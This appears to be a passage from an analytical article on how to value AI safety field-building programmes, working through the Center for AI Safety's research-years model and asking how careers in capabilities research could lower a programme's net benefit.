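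Sending capabilities hires to a laboratory that is only slightly more careful than its rivals may not reduce the danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how an outsider should subsidise developers who trade safety against performance. Helping a developer that cares much more about safety than its competitors often reduces the danger, but helping one that cares only somewhat more can often increase it. The model concerns subsidies, not careers, and its results depend on how the risks from different developers combine. But skilled recruits are a kind of subsidy, so the effect of sending engineers to the most careful laboratory may depend on how much more careful it is. A critic of 80,000 Hours also worried that its recommendations would improve a laboratory's reputation and so help it recruit people who never took the advice.

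### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety commissioned a more detailed model of field-building, published in 2023. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a year of full-time work by an average research scientist on adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). As *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains, for each of the next 60 years the model multiplies the time a participant spends on research by the value of their type of job, their ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity, the chance that they are still in AI, and a discount for work done later. It adds up the years, then subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme.

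The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, an expected 1.16 research years per student. Without the programme they would have worked on topics of little relevance to safety, which count as zero. The programme therefore produces 11.6 expected research years, or 58 per million dollars.

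The published model would also give a career in capabilities a weight of zero, because it has no negative weight for harmful research. Suppose the programme also gave each student an extra 4% chance of a career in capabilities research, and each year of that work did w times as much harm as a year of safety research did good. The programme's net benefit would then be 11.6 − 23.2w research years. It would break even at a w of 0.5, like the invented broad community. At a w of 0.2, its benefit would fall by 40%, to about 7 research years.

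The missing weight can bias the results in either direction. Without it, the model overstates the value of programmes for undecided students, some of whom may go on to build more powerful models because of what they learned. But it understates the value of programmes that persuade working AI researchers to leave capabilities for safety, because it leaves out the harm they would have done by staying.

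*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates that a $5,200 social event at a leading machine-learning conference produced 150 research years, compared with 50 for a hypothetical $350,000 student group modelled on those at top universities. The event cost only about $15 per person and attracted many professors, each of whom counts as ten scientists in the paper's model. Most attendees presumably worked in AI already, so the event could hardly have brought many newcomers into capabilities.

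In the model, an engineer is worth a tenth as much as a scientist. That ratio may be reasonable for safety research, but it would be a poor guide to the harm done by an engineer who helps train frontier models.

Unlike the formula, the model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done five years from now is worth only about a third as much as work done today. Together with adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, this reduces the student group's benefit from 980 research years to 50. A similar discount should apply to capabilities work, and it could change a programme's net effect. If one student starts training models straight after graduating while another spends five years on a doctorate before doing useful safety research, w would have to include the first student's head start.

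These results are imprecise. The programme analyses describe their assumptions as first-pass guesses, mostly made after "a short moment of thought". Switching between two plausible views of which research topics matter could change the estimated benefit a thousandfold. A negative weight for capabilities work would be just as uncertain. If a year of capabilities research did a tenth as much harm as a year of robustness research did good, 500 discounted years of capabilities research would cancel the student group's benefit. In the model, research on hidden faults planted in AI systems is worth ten times as much as robustness research. If a year of capabilities research did as much harm as a year of that research did good, five discounted years would be enough.

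The estimates of how much the professional programmes changed people's research came from asking practitioners what they believed. One reader thought the method might help an organisation turn its own intuitions into decisions but was not much use to anyone else. The analysis of the programmes acknowledges that the method is not robust, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. Such a study could estimate s − s0 and c − c0 directly if it recorded moves into both capabilities and safety work.
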